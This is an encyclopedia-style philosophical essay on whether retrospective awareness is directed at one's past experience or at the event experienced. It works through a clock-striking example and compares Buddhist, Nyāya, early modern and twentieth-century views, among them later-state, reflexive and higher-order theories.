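# Awareness of one's own past experience: philosophical accounts of what it is directed at

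## What it is to be aware of an experience one has just had

Retrospective awareness is present awareness of an earlier experience of one's own, whether it ended a second or a year ago. People have it when they catch themselves daydreaming, when they tell a doctor how a pain felt in the night, or when they realise that they have been hearing a noise for some time. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed since at least the nineteenth century about whether such awareness is of the earlier experience itself or only of the thing experienced.

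In the usual example, a woman is reading when a clock in the next room begins to strike. She does not notice it until the fourth stroke, and then finds that she can count the three before it.

In *Time and Free Will* (1889), the French philosopher Henri Bergson describes a clock striking the hour while he was writing. He noticed only after several strokes, but could still turn his attention back, count four and add them to the ones he was then hearing. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quotes a similar case from the physiologist Sigmund Exner, in which the listener notices only after the striking has stopped. Exner adds a demonstration in which one person counts the lines on a printed page as fast as he can while another walks a few steps about the room. According to Exner, if the person counting is then asked where the other stood, he will reply, quite definitely,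 that the other walked. But the trace of such an experience vanishes within a few seconds unless the person attends to it.

Bergson also explained how he arrived at his number. He remembered the strokes as something like a musical phrase with a character of its own, rather than as four separate sounds. He rebuilt the phrase in imagination with one stroke, then two, then three, and each attempt felt wrong until he reached four. This is one man's report on himself. If it holds for the reader too, she gets her "three" by reconstructing the sounds and checking the result against a remembered impression, not simply by reading off what is there.

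At the fourth stroke, she could be aware of the three earlier strokes, her hearing of them, or both.

### The hearing and the sound

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. The word has no special connection with intending to do things. A mental state can be about something that does not exist. For example, a child's fear of the wolf under the bed is about a wolf, though there is no wolf. Philosophers call whatever a state is about its *object*, which can be an event or a fact as well as a physical thing. When the reader hears a stroke, the hearing is the experience and the sound is its object.

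The clock's stroke and the reader's hearing of it are easy to distinguish in principle. The stroke was loud, came from the next room and would have occurred in an empty house. Her hearing of it was inattentive and would not have occurred if she had been wearing earplugs. A tape recording could prove that the clock struck without proving that she heard it. Awareness of the hearing, as opposed to the sound, is called *inner awareness*, and retrospective awareness is inner awareness of a past experience.

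The distinction between an experience and its object is much harder to maintain in memory, and good writers blur it. James first defines memory proper as "the knowledge of a former state of mind" after it has dropped from consciousness. In the same sentence he corrects this, with an "or rather", to the knowledge of an event or fact, together with the consciousness that we have thought or experienced it before. The reader who thinks back a week later remembers her hearing of the strokes under the first definition, but under the second she remembers the strokes, with the added consciousness of having heard them. Bergson thought blurring the distinction came naturally to everyone, because we confuse a constantly changing feeling with the stable external object that causes it and with the word for that object.

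In some memories, the past item has to be something mental, or nearly so. James Mill, whom William James quotes at length, gives his own recollection of Polyphemus's cave in Homer as an example. The cave never existed and nobody witnessed the scene in it, so Mill recalls his own earlier conceiving of the cave along with the cave itself. The clock example is less clear because the strokes did occur, and a memory of them could be about the strokes alone.

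Psychologists use the term *episodic memory* for memory of a particular event one lived through, as opposed to memory of facts or skills. Having lived through an event is not enough to make one's memory of it episodic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who remembers that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents later told him. He remembers the visit merely as a fact, even though it is part of his own past. A reader whose husband calls out "that's four" is in the same position with the first three strokes.

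Theorists disagree about what episodic memory involves. In his early work, the psychologist Endel Tulving described it as a store of what happened, where and when. Others also require the rememberer to grasp her own relation to the event, either that it lies in her past or that it caused her present memory. James had earlier written that a remembered fact must be dated in *my* past and have a certain "warmth and intimacy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this richer definition implies that animals and young children do not remember episodically, and that a memory has content the original experience lacked. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving focus on the experience itself. They attribute episodic recall to "autonoetic" (roughly, self-knowing) consciousness, by which healthy adults become aware of their subjective experiences in the past, present and future. Psychologists have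 thus defined episodic memory both by the event and by the person's experience of it, which leaves open which of the two a person is aware of when she remembers.

### A moment ago, just now, last week

How long ago the experience took place makes a difference, since what holds for a second may not hold for a week.

In the shortest-range case, a listener to a melody is still aware of one note as the next sounds, and hears the first give way to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* draws the natural conclusion from such cases that awareness must be able to take in an interval and not just an instant. James called awareness of what has just passed primary memory. He insisted that its object has never left consciousness and so is not brought back. The object is at the rear end of what he called the specious present, the stretch of time that we intuit directly,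 which he thought several seconds long.

A person can also notice a thought a moment after having it, as when someone looks up from a page and realises that he was planning dinner. Philosophers usually count this as introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) includes among its minimum conditions for introspection that it be directed at one's current or immediately past mental life. Whether the target is current or just past depends on the theory. If introspection detects a mental state by a causal process, we should expect a brief lapse between the state and the judgment about it, which suggests that the target is already just past. If the judgment creates or contains the state it is about, the target is more naturally understood as current. In *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tried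 to study just-past experience by giving people beepers that sounded at long intervals and asking what they had been experiencing immediately before the beep. Ideally, with a little practice, they could turn their attention to that moment within a second.

A person can also recall an experience from longer ago. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may know that she was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but she cannot know this by introspection alone. By introspection she can at most know that she now has a vivid memory of having thought about him. For James, such recall is memory proper, in which an object that has been completely absent from consciousness revives.

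In the psychological model that Atkinson and Shiffrin proposed in 1968, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, sensory information persists for less than a second, a short-term store lasts up to thirty seconds, and a long-term store has no fixed limit. These divisions do not match the three cases neatly. They concern how long information survives, which leaves open whether a person who draws on it is aware of an earlier experience or of an earlier event.

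The clock example is useful partly because it falls on the border between still holding an experience in mind and recalling it. If the strokes come two seconds apart, the first is six seconds old when the fourth sounds. That is about as far back as James's specious present could plausibly reach, and about when Exner's trace should be fading. The reader may still hold the early strokes in mind, or she may have lost them and then recalled them; the description of the case is compatible with either. If she thinks of the same evening a week later, she can only be recalling it.

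### Retrowareness

In *Consciousness and Memory*, the psychologist Thomas Natsoulas (1986) introduced the single term "retrowareness" for all these cases. It means an awareness of some fact about one particular event or situation in the past, provided that the awareness is veridical, nonperceptual and occurrent.

A retrowareness is veridical, meaning that it gets the past right. If the clock had struck only twice before the reader noticed, her impression of three earlier strokes would not qualify, however convincing it seemed to her. A retrowareness is also nonperceptual, so her hearing of the fourth stroke does not count. It is occurrent, meaning that it is an episode in her mental life that happens at a particular time, unlike her knowledge of her own birthday, which she has even when asleep. Finally, it must be of a particular past event, so the general belief that clocks strike the hour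 is not a retrowareness.

The definition does not require the event to be mental or even, by its wording, to be one that the person lived through. Natsoulas treats the relation between retrowareness and remembering as a further topic. The reader's awareness that the clock struck three times is a retrowareness, and so is her awareness, if she has one, that she *heard* it strike three times. Awareness of one's own past experience is therefore a special case of retrowareness, and someone could have many retrowarenesses without ever having one of this kind. In *The intentionality of retrowareness*, Natsoulas (1988) took up the separate question of what makes a retrowareness be about its object, which he proposed to explain by the retrowareness's own content and structure.

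The term makes the question about the clock more precise. At the fourth stroke the reader has at least one retrowareness, and the question is whether any of its objects is part of her own mental life.

### Four problems

Anyone who holds that this awareness is directed at the past experience itself has to explain how she can be aware of something that no longer exists. "Yesterday's feeling is dead and buried," James wrote, and a similar feeling today is no more a memory of it than today's clock-stroke is a memory of yesterday's. The present thought cannot contain the earlier one either, since both would then have to occur at the same time. This limitation troubled Bernecker (2025) in *Remembering Memory* when he looked for an account of how we know our past thoughts.

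The experience is also difficult to separate from the event. In another passage that William James quotes, James Mill reports that he could not recall George III addressing Parliament without also having the idea that he had witnessed it. If the two ideas always occur together, it is hard to tell whether the witnessing is part of what he remembers or something he adds.

There could also be a regress. If the reader's hearing is conscious only because she has a further awareness of it, and the same is true of that awareness, then she needs an awareness of that awareness too, and so on without end. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy used such a regress to argue that we do not come to know our experiences by experiencing them, but Natsoulas, in the series *The case for intrinsic theory*, denies that the rival theories lead to one.

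Finally, looking back may alter or create the experience we seem to find, much as opening a refrigerator turns on its light and may lead a child to think the light is always on. Schwitzgebel argues that if I suddenly notice that a clock tower has chimed twice, it does not follow that I consciously experienced the chimes, because I may have processed them nonconsciously and stored them. Bergson, relying on careful self-questioning, was confident that the unnoticed strokes had affected his consciousness.

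### Four views of the clock

There are four rival views on these problems. All are compatible with the reader getting the number right, but they differ on what she is aware of when she does.

According to the *later-state view*, a person can know of an experience only through a distinct, later state. On this view, the reader heard three strokes without knowing that she was hearing them, and at the fourth she entered a new state directed at that earlier hearing.

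The *reflexive view* is that every conscious experience includes awareness of itself while it occurs. So if the reader heard the strokes consciously, she was at least dimly aware of hearing them at the time, and she draws on that awareness when she counts back.

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, gave the classic version of the *retention view*, on which present consciousness still holds its own just-past phases without any act of recall. At the fourth stroke, the earlier strokes and the hearing of them are both still present to the reader *as* just past, and she only has to attend to them. Husserl called this holding retention and distinguished it from recollection, an act that brings back what consciousness no longer holds. The reader will need recollection to remember the strokes next week.

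On the *world-directed view*, looking back makes a person aware of past events, not of past experiences as such. When the reader looks back, she is aware only of the clock's three strokes. If she adds that she must have heard them, she is inferring something about herself from what she can now say about the clock.

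## The view that only a later state can know an earlier one

Indian Buddhists and European philosophers independently arrived at the later-state view, on which someone who hears a clock learns of her hearing only once it is over. The view makes knowledge of one's own mind resemble knowledge of anything else, in that the knower is separate from what is known. But it seems odd that someone could be hearing a clock, let alone be in pain, and not know it until afterwards.

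### Nothing causes itself

Among Buddhists the question arose from a dispute about the Buddha's omniscience. The dispute was over whether, when the Buddha knows that all things lack a self, he also knows that very act of knowing. The Mahāsāṃghika school held that he does, because the mind can know itself while it knows other things. The rival Sarvāstivāda school denied this. *Self-Awareness in Tibetan Buddhism* (Mascarello 2025) cites a text by Kātyāyaniputra, who lived around the first century BC, according to which an awareness can know everything except itself and whatever accompanies it, such as the feelings that share its object. In a note, *Self-Cognition?* (Hu 2018) quotes a later compendium of the school, which adds that two moments are enough to know everything. In the first moment the awareness knows everything but itself and what accompanies it, and in the next it knows those as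 well.

Saṃghabhadra, who wrote in the fifth century, supplied the core argument. He assumed that the thing known is among the conditions that cause the knowledge of it. He also held that A is a condition of B only if B arises when A is present and fails to arise when A is absent, much as we establish that fire causes smoke by finding smoke with fire and none without it. Applying this test to a cognition and itself would require a case in which the cognition is absent and the same cognition therefore fails to arise. Saṃghabhadra thought no such case made sense, since "it is never the case that a dharma lacks itself". (A dharma here is one of the basic momentary items that make up the world, such as a cognition.) A cognition is therefore not among its own conditions, so it cannot know itself.

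Hu argues that a cognition does not pass the test merely because it is present when it is present and absent when it is absent. This claim has no content, since we cannot even conceive of a cognition being present without itself. The fact that people can touch their own bodies does not show that a cognition can know itself either, because a hand and a knee are different parts of a body, whereas a single momentary cognition has no parts.

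The school's older texts also offered comparisons. A fingertip cannot touch itself, a knife blade cannot cut itself, and a strong man cannot carry himself. The Mahāsāṃghikas compared the mind to a lamp, which lights itself as it lights the room. Saṃghabhadra answered that by the same reasoning a fire ought to burn itself and darkness ought to hide itself. Defenders of the lamp comparison replied that we could not see a lamp if it did not light itself. These comparisons don't settle much, because the dispute is about whether a mind is more like a knife or a lamp. The Sarvāstivādins themselves treated the comparisons as secondary and rested their case on causation.

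The causal argument is better, but it does not fully support the later-state view. If it works, it shows that a cognition can be known only by a different cognition, but not that the different cognition must come later. The Sarvāstivādins could not say that causes always precede their effects, because on their own theory of perception the thing seen and the seeing of it exist in the same moment. A simultaneous second cognition would therefore satisfy the argument, unless a person can have only one cognition at a time. According to Mascarello, the Mahāsāṃghikas held that two minds could work at once. Hu considers a related objection, that the causes of a cognition might produce an awareness of it at the same moment, and suggests that the Sarvāstivādins could have replied that one set of causes cannot have a second effect. That is hard to believe of causes in general, since a slammed door can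 both wake a baby and crack a window.

The argument also assumes that self-knowledge is causal. People who think an experience is aware of itself usually deny that anything causes this awareness. Hu puts the burden on them to explain how the awareness is related to the experience, if not causally, and why we sometimes perceive things without being aware of perceiving them.

Vasumitra, another Sarvāstivāda scholar, argued that if a mistaken view knew itself, it would know itself to be mistaken, and would then be a correct view. Mascarello points out that a man can be aware that he believes the earth is flat without being aware that the belief is false. Vasumitra's better argument was that a cognition needs both a subject and an object to produce it, so a cognition of itself would have only one of its two causes. But this is close to Saṃghabhadra's argument and has the same limits.

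### The first moment and the next

Saṃghabhadra also described how a person comes to know her own experience. He distinguished three kinds of perception, which he said occur over two moments. For these Buddhists, a moment is the smallest unit of time, though it still has some duration.

Suppose the clock strikes and the reader hears it. In the first moment, her hearing arises together with the sound and her working sense of hearing. Saṃghabhadra calls this sense-based perception. A pleasant, painful or neutral feeling arises with it, along with attention, an act of classifying and some stirring of the will. These belong to experiential perception. Hu compares them and the hearing to the legs of a tripod, because they support one another.

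In the next moment a new cognition arises, which the school calls mental consciousness. It has no organ of its own. The cognition that has just ceased serves as its organ, as the ear did for hearing, and the content of that earlier cognition is its object. The reader can judge only now "that was a clock", "I have heard something", or "I have felt something". If her discernment is weak at the time, she grasps the bare object but cannot put it into words.

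Saṃghabhadra applied the same scheme to pain. In a passage that Hu quotes in Chinese, he wrote that a painful feeling does its harm in the first moment but is not yet an object of awareness. It can become one only after it has ceased, when it gives rise to a present act of remembering. He calls this remembering the time of awareness. On this account, all knowledge of one's own experience is a kind of memory, even when the delay is too short to notice.

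The clock example is harder for the model to explain than the pain example. An enormous number of moments separate the first stroke from the fourth, and the model explains only how each cognition knows the one before it. Hu describes every consciousness as depending on its predecessor "with registered data", so information about the first stroke could in principle be passed along to the fourth. But the reader's awareness would then depend on a long chain of intermediaries, and a defender of the model would have to explain why it is about the original hearing and not about the last link in the chain.

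In *Whose Consciousness?* (2021), the philosopher Christian Coseru objects to the whole approach. He argues that the idea of a pain a person doesn't know about until she reflects on it is confused, because we get the concept of pain from feeling pain, and that she can only reflect on what is already present to her. Saṃghabhadra's partial answer is that the pain does hurt in the first moment, but the awareness that it hurts comes later. Whether this meets the objection depends on whether hurting is already a way of being aware of the pain. Coseru thinks it is. Saṃghabhadra would say that a person can be affected by something, including pain, before she knows about it.

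The Nyāya school, a non-Buddhist tradition best known for its logic, held a view of this sort without accepting Buddhist ideas about momentary dharmas. It held that we become aware of a cognition through a further cognition that immediately follows it. Coseru describes this further cognition, called *anuvyavasāya* in Sanskrit, as an "inward" perception. In the clock example, the reader would first have the cognition that a clock is striking and then the cognition that she is hearing it strike. The Naiyāyikas, as followers of the school are known, believed that both cognitions belong to a lasting self, whose existence the Buddhists rejected.

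Nyāya's account also differs from a third position in the Indian debate, on which people infer their own mental states from signs. Coseru's example is someone who finds a bite mark on his skin and concludes that a spider has bitten him. For the Naiyāyikas, the second cognition is a perception, so the reader perceives her hearing a moment after it occurs rather than inferring it.

### The thinker who cannot divide

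In Europe, the view appears in Thomas Hobbes's objections to Descartes's *Meditations*, the third set printed with the book in 1641. Hobbes accepted the premise "I think" but argued that the thing that thinks is a body. In making this argument, he said that a person can think that he *was* thinking, since that is remembering, but cannot think that he *is* thinking. If he could, we might ask how he knows that he knows, and so on for ever.

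Descartes hardly engaged with Hobbes's view that only a later state can know an earlier one. In *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), Jonathan Bennett's modernised version of the exchanges with Hobbes and Arnauld, Descartes asks who ever supposed that one thought could be the subject of another. He seems to have taken Hobbes to mean what *has* a thought, when Hobbes meant what a thought is *about*. His real disagreement appears three objections later, in a reply about the word "idea", where he says that when he wants or fears something, he simultaneously perceives that he wants or fears it. This directly contradicts Hobbes, but Descartes gives no argument for it.

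Hobbes needs to explain how anyone knows, now, that "I think" is true. He answers that we cannot conceive of an act without someone who performs it, just as we cannot conceive of jumping without a jumper. But this only lets us infer a thinker from the thinking, and we must already have noticed the thinking. Bennett fills the gap with an editorial insertion, "our immediate awareness of some thinking". This is a natural repair, but it is hard to reconcile with Hobbes's claim a few lines later that nobody can think that he is thinking. A strict follower of Hobbes would have to say that "I think" always reports a thought that has just ended.

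Two centuries later the French philosopher Auguste Comte made a similar point to attack psychology, in a passage James quotes at length. Comte argued that to observe his own reasoning as it happened, a thinker would have to divide in two, one part reasoning and the other watching. This is impossible because the same organ would have to do both. He thought that philosophers who advise us to withdraw from every other mental activity first make things worse, because this leaves nothing in the mind to observe. Comte made an exception for the passions, which he believed had separate organs, though he thought that a strong passion leaves a person in no condition to observe it.

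The exception weakens Comte's argument, which relies on the claim that the same organ does both the thinking and the observing. If one part of the brain can monitor another, then the thinker can divide in the way the argument rules out. Saṃghabhadra's argument avoids this weakness because it is about a single cognition, not the organ that has it.

John Stuart Mill replied to Comte, as most psychologists would now, that we can study a mental act "through the medium of memory" the moment after it has happened, while the impression is fresh. He thought that we generally get our best knowledge of our intellectual acts this way. But he did not quite hold the later-state view, because he also wrote that we know of our reasonings "either at the very time, or by memory the moment after". Knowledge by memory was enough to defeat Comte, so Mill did not have to choose between the two.

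James thought Mill had described the practice correctly, and that Comte was right that a feeling must already be past before anyone can name, judge or perceive it. "No subjective state, whilst present, is its own object," he wrote. He argued that sentences such as "I feel tired" are only apparent counterexamples. The speaker seems to have the feeling and observe it at the same time, but his present state is one of *saying-I-feel-tired*. That state is quite different from the tiredness he felt an instant earlier and now reports, and naming the tiredness has somewhat weakened it.

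The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one James drew. It shows that reporting a feeling differs from having it. It may also show that the report alters the feeling, though the only evidence for that is what James says he noticed in himself. Neither point excludes a dim awareness of being tired that comes with the tiredness and needs no words. James would have answered with his remark that if having feelings were enough, "babies in the cradle would be psychologists, and infallible ones". But a psychologist has to name, classify and compare his mental states, and nobody thinks that babies do that. James himself notes that Franz Brentano, who firmly believed in immediate inner awareness, sharply distinguished feeling something from perceiving it by a later act of reflection. Brentano could therefore have accepted nearly everything James says about tiredness.

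### Knowing without a watcher

Two philosophers held that a mental state can be known only by a later one, but they tried to avoid the tempting picture of the later state as an inner observer.

Much of Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacks the picture of the mind as a private theatre that only its owner can watch. Ryle took from Hume the observation that nobody can calmly inspect his own panic, because a calm person is not panicking. Yet we seem to know as much about panic as about any other state of mind, and we know about it by looking back. Ryle saw no reason why looking back should not be enough for knowing our other states too. He thought ordinary speech already suggested this, since we say that a man *catches* himself daydreaming, which implies that the daydream was already under way when he noticed it.

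Ryle insisted that retrospection, as he called it, works the same way for outward actions as for private thoughts. A man can catch himself scratching just as he can catch himself daydreaming, and he can report the sums he did on paper as well as those he did in his head. He never has to divide his attention, because he remembers the act after doing it. Remembering an episode well does not guarantee that he understands it. He may vividly remember yesterday's twinge and still not know whether it was compassion or guilt.

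On Ryle's view, the reader at the fourth stroke is aware of having heard the strokes, rather than of the strokes themselves. He says that what he recalls is always something of the form "myself doing so and so", and therefore "not a clap of thunder but hearing the clap of thunder". He argues that retrospection gives a person items from her own autobiography, and the thunder is not one of those. This seems too quick, since people do say that they remember the thunder. James's corrected definition of memory, on which the reader remembers the strokes with the added consciousness that she heard them, would cover the case equally well. Ryle has shown that her memory must involve her in some way, but not that it is about her hearing.

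Ryle also gave an account of knowing what one is doing *while* one does it, so he was less strict about the delay than his remarks on retrospection suggest. On this account, a man working through an argument knows what he is doing because he is ready for the next step and ready to answer if somebody asks him what he is up to. Ryle compares him to a gardener who expects rain all afternoon, and who leaves the watering-can in the shed and keeps his coat handy without repeatedly telling himself that it will rain. Similarly, someone can know that he is whistling without the fact continually flashing upon him. Ryle says that people do not usually remember such flashes, and that if there were some, we could ask whether it also flashed on the person that they were occurring.

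Someone who surprises himself with an unplanned joke did not, in this sense, know what he was doing. The reader is likewise surprised to find that she has been hearing a clock, though all evening she has been ready to say that she was reading. By Ryle's test, she knew at the time that she was reading but had to learn afterwards that she had been hearing the clock.

According to Natsoulas, Brian O'Shaughnessy held that we acquire knowledge of our experiences automatically as they occur, without any conscious thought about them. This knowledge stays latent until a later act of remembering draws on it. In his view, these acts of remembering are the only awareness, in the full sense, that we have of our own experiences. They involve no inference and are more like thoughts than perceptions, so a person who looks back is not inspecting anything.

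This fits the clock example rather well. It explains how the reader can turn out to know something she never noticed herself learning, and why the knowledge made no difference until she had a use for it. It also changes the later-state view, because O'Shaughnessy holds that the knowledge begins at the time of the experience and only the awareness comes later. A strict defender of the view, such as Hobbes, would ask how the knowledge could begin so early.

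Natsoulas similarly asks how an experience gives rise to knowledge of itself, if the later remembering gets its content from the latent knowledge. O'Shaughnessy answers that every experience is its own "extensional object", meaning that it is aware of itself in the sense in which a perception is aware of the thing perceived, although it applies no concepts to itself and does not represent itself. Natsoulas calls the theory equivocal. The criticism is understandable, because O'Shaughnessy set out to explain inner awareness by memory, but his explanation rests on a relation between an experience and itself, which the reflexive view also posits.

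### The long-distance driver

The best-known modern example for such views comes from the philosopher David Armstrong. A man who has been driving for a long time "comes to" and realises that for some while he has not been aware of what he was doing. He must have been seeing the road, or he would have left it. Armstrong concluded that the driver had perceptual consciousness but lacked introspective consciousness, a perception-like awareness of what is going on in one's own mind.

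In Saṃghabhadra's terms, according to Hu, the driver had the sense-based perception of the first moment and the feelings that accompany it, but not the mental consciousness of the next moment. Saṃghabhadra and Armstrong both treated introspection as a causal process that has one mental state as its object and a different one as its outcome, and both denied that it needs an inner organ or a little man to operate it. Armstrong wrote that a machine can scan itself only in the sense in which a man can eat himself, a comparison similar to that of the knife that cannot cut itself. Hu complains that Armstrong never showed *why* the scanner must be distinct from what it scans, and offers Saṃghabhadra's causal argument as the missing reason.

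If the link is causal, a person might have a pain and not become aware of it, or, like a frightened patient in a dentist's chair, become aware of a pain he does not have. A causal link would also make it something of an accident that each of us has this access to only one mind. Armstrong thought telepathic knowledge of other people's mental states was at least conceivable, and Hu notes that Indian Buddhists accepted as fact that some people could perceive the minds of others.

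Recognising a mental state as one's own may be a further step beyond being aware of it. Armstrong cites the dying Mrs Gradgrind in Dickens's *Hard Times*, who thinks there is a pain somewhere in the room but will not say for certain that she has got it. If she can be aware of a pain in this way, then one can be aware of a mental state without being aware of it as one's own, and awareness of it as one's own needs a separate explanation.

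Armstrong's account is one of the *higher-order* theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has another mental state about it. Armstrong and William Lycan treat the higher-order state as a kind of perception. David Rosenthal treats it as a thought, partly because a perception should have its own sensory quality, and being aware of one's hearing does not seem to add any quality to the sound. Lycan replies that inner perception need not resemble outer perception in every way. Hu suggests a bolder reply on Saṃghabhadra's behalf, that every cognition, including one by which we know another cognition, has its own accompanying feeling and attention.

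Higher-order theories differ from the later-state view in timing. They usually hold that the second state occurs at roughly the same time as the first, because it is supposed to explain what makes the first state conscious while it lasts. Armstrong allowed that the two might occur at the same instant. Hu thinks this may be a small difference, since Armstrong's instant could be longer than a Buddhist moment. But the difference is large in the driver's case. When he comes to, he has a new state about his earlier driving. A later-state theorist can count that as an ordinary case of knowing one's own experience, a little more delayed than most. Someone who requires the two states to coincide must say that the new state comes too late to make his earlier seeing conscious, so he now knows about a stretch of *unconscious* seeing. They must also say that the reader's hearing of the first three strokes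 was unconscious, even though she counts them correctly.

*The stream of consciousness* (Natsoulas, 1995) offers a way to soften this verdict. It counts a mental state as conscious only if the person is immediately aware of it or could be. The reader could have noticed her hearing at any time had she been less absorbed in her book, so her hearing meets at least this condition. The drawback is that "conscious" now describes an awareness she might have had.

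The driver's case is also open to doubt. He may have been dimly aware of seeing the road throughout but kept no memory of it, in which case he is wrong about his past state of mind when he comes to. Many philosophers treat blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they cannot see, as unconscious vision. Coseru raises a similar doubt about this view, citing research by Overgaard and colleagues according to which blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. Neither point refutes Armstrong, but they mean that the driver's case is not enough to support his argument by itself.

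### Which experience is it about?

Natsoulas has made the most sustained criticism of James's version of the view. He calls it an *appendage* theory because it treats inner awareness as a separate mental event added to the one it is about. In *The case for intrinsic theory IV* he groups Rosenthal with James. He prefers the reflexive view, which he calls *intrinsic* theory.

His main challenge, in *What is wrong with the appendage theory of consciousness?* (1993), is that an appendage theorist has to explain how the added awareness is about one particular mental event. This can be hard to explain. In the clock example, the reader heard three strokes that sounded nearly alike, and her three hearings were nearly alike too. If she now thinks back to the second hearing, something must make her thought about that one and not about the first or the third.

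A defender's most obvious answer is that the later awareness is about whatever caused it. Saṃghabhadra can say this without adding anything to his theory, because he already holds that the earlier cognition produces the later one. Natsoulas explains in the second part of his critique of James (1996) that, for James, the total brain process produces a mental state and then often produces a further state that gives immediate awareness of the first. The brain therefore causes both states, and the first does not cause the second. To give the same answer, James would have to add that the brain activity that produces the first state affects the activity that produces the second. That is plausible enough and consistent with his theory.

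Another possible answer is that position in time determines which experience an awareness is about. When James says "I feel tired", his awareness could be about the tiredness because the tiredness came immediately before it. This does not explain the reader's case, because she has three or four other experiences in between. She could instead use a description, such as "my hearing of the second stroke", but she would then pick out the right experience only if she had the order right, and James doubted that anyone can be sure of the order of feelings in rapid succession.

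So causation is the defender's best answer, though it has a difficulty. The reader's hearing helped to cause her present awareness, but so did the clock's strokes, which came earlier on the same causal path. A defender who says only that awareness is about its cause gives no reason to think that the reader, looking back, is aware of her hearing and not just of the three strokes.

Natsoulas's preferred theory avoids the problem while an experience lasts, because an experience that is aware of itself does not need to find its object. But by the fourth stroke the reader's earlier hearings are over, and so is any awareness they had of themselves. To be aware of them now, she needs a present state that is about a past one, so an intrinsic theorist has to answer the question that Natsoulas put to James.

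## The view that every experience is aware of itself

Dignāga, an Indian Buddhist who lived from about 480 to 540, based his case for the reflexive view on memory. Someone who has seen a blue cloth can later remember both the cloth and seeing it. Dignāga argued that she could not remember the seeing unless she had been aware of it at the time, and that no second cognition could have given her that awareness. The seeing must therefore have been aware of itself. This does not mean that it was aware of a *self*. Finnigan (2018) points out in *Is Consciousness Reflexively Self-Aware?* that Dignāga's thesis involves neither a lasting owner of experiences nor an "I" that each experience represents.

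### What memory brings back

According to Hattori's translation in *Dignaga's Theory of Direct Knowledge*, Dignāga begins from the fact that after perceiving a thing, we later recall both the thing and our perceiving of it. He adds that nobody recalls what she has not experienced. This applies to seeing a colour as well as to the colour itself, so nobody can recall seeing a colour unless she was aware of seeing it.

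Kellner (2010), in *Self-Awareness (svasaṃvedana) in Dignāga's Pramāṇasamuccaya and -vṛtti*, notes that Dignāga does not explain why memory should depend on earlier experience in this way. His seventh-century successor Dharmakīrti offered a reason. If people could remember cognitions that they had never experienced, he said, their knowledge of their own past cognitions would be no different from their knowledge of other people's. The reader can infer that her husband heard the clock from the fact that he looked up at it, but she doesn't seem to find out in this way that she heard it herself. The most attractive thing about the reflexive view is probably that it explains why people can know their own pasts in a way that they can't know other people's. Saṃghabhadra would reject the comparison with colours, because for him the memory of a pain is the first awareness of it.

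Dignāga also used memory to argue that every cognition has two "appearances", one of its object and one of itself. Suppose a man sees blue and later remembers seeing it. If his seeing had only the appearance of blue, his memory of that seeing would also have only the appearance of blue, and he could not tell the memory from the seeing. If the seeing and the memory each had only its own appearance, neither would contain blue, and they would not differ in content. People can tell the two apart, so each cognition must have both appearances. Jinendrabuddhi, who wrote a commentary on Dignāga in about the eighth century, added that we can remember that a past perception was visual and not auditory. Mascarello observes that none of this depends on whether the blue exists outside the mind.

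The argument identifies something besides the object that the man could later remember, but it does not show that he was aware of it at the time. A photograph, for example, has its own grain as well as the appearance of its subject, and it is aware of neither. To conclude from the two appearances that an experience is aware of itself, Dignāga also needs his premise about memory and an argument that nothing other than the seeing itself could have made the man aware of it.

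### The regress

Dignāga imagines an opponent who says that we experience a cognition through another cognition, just as we experience a colour through a cognition. The clock example can illustrate Dignāga's reply, with C1 standing for the reader's hearing of the first stroke.

1. The reader later remembers C1.
2. A person can remember only what she was aware of before.
3. So the reader was aware of C1, either through C1 itself or through a separate cognition, C2.
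4. Suppose she was aware of it through C2. She can later remember C2 as well.
5. By step 2 she must have been aware of C2, and according to the opponent this took a further cognition, C3.
6. She can remember C3 too, so there must have been a C4, and so on without end.
7. If every cognition had to have another cognition of it, her mind could never move on from the clock to anything else. But it does move on.
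8. So she was aware of C1 through C1 itself.

Step 7 matters because an endless series is not obviously absurd if it is spread out over time. The reader would need only one new cognition at each moment, directed at the one before. Dignāga objects that she could then never turn to a different object. In Hattori's translation, "the cognition of one thing would not transit to that of another", although everybody admits that it does.

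The opponent can resist the argument at step 4. He can say that C2 made the reader aware of C1 although she was never aware of C2, so no C3 is needed. This is not strange in general, since a witness can identify a burglar even if nobody was watching the witness.

Dignāga answers that we do remember C2. Sometimes this is true. The next day the reader may tell a friend about the moment when she noticed that she had been hearing a clock, and if step 2 is correct, she must have been aware of that noticing. But it is doubtful that she also remembers being aware of noticing, and most people would have no such memories long before the fifth or sixth level. An endless series requires a memory at every level. Without one, the opponent can let the series stop at the first cognition that the reader does not remember, and her mind is then free to return to her book.

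A defender might say that the reader *could* remember the cognition at every level, even if she does not. But "could" has two senses here. She could recite a poem she has learned, and she could also recite one she has never seen, if only she had learned it. The opponent can grant that she could have remembered C3 in the second sense, because she would have remembered it if there had been a C4, but it does not follow that there was one.

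*On the Argument of Infinite Regress in Proving Self-awareness* finds two regress arguments in Dignāga, only one of which depends on memory.

According to the same article (2018), Dharmakīrti used the other one twice, and its early critics included the Indian philosophers Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Bhaṭṭa Jayanta. Dharmakīrti relied on a stronger premise, that a cognition can make us aware of something only if we are aware of the cognition itself. If he was right, C2 could not have made the reader aware of C1 unless she was aware of C2, so the opponent's reply fails. But an opponent can reject this premise, as anyone who accepts Armstrong's description of the long-distance driver already does.

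So the regress refutes only the claim that a person is aware of *every* one of her cognitions, and always through another one, not the later-state view itself. Kellner reads Dignāga's arguments more modestly, as inferences to the best explanation. On that reading, Dignāga can admit that the series might stop and still argue that self-awareness explains the reader's memory more simply, because it requires no extra cognitions that she never notices. This case is reasonable but not decisive, since saying that the hearing was aware of itself explains little about how it could be.

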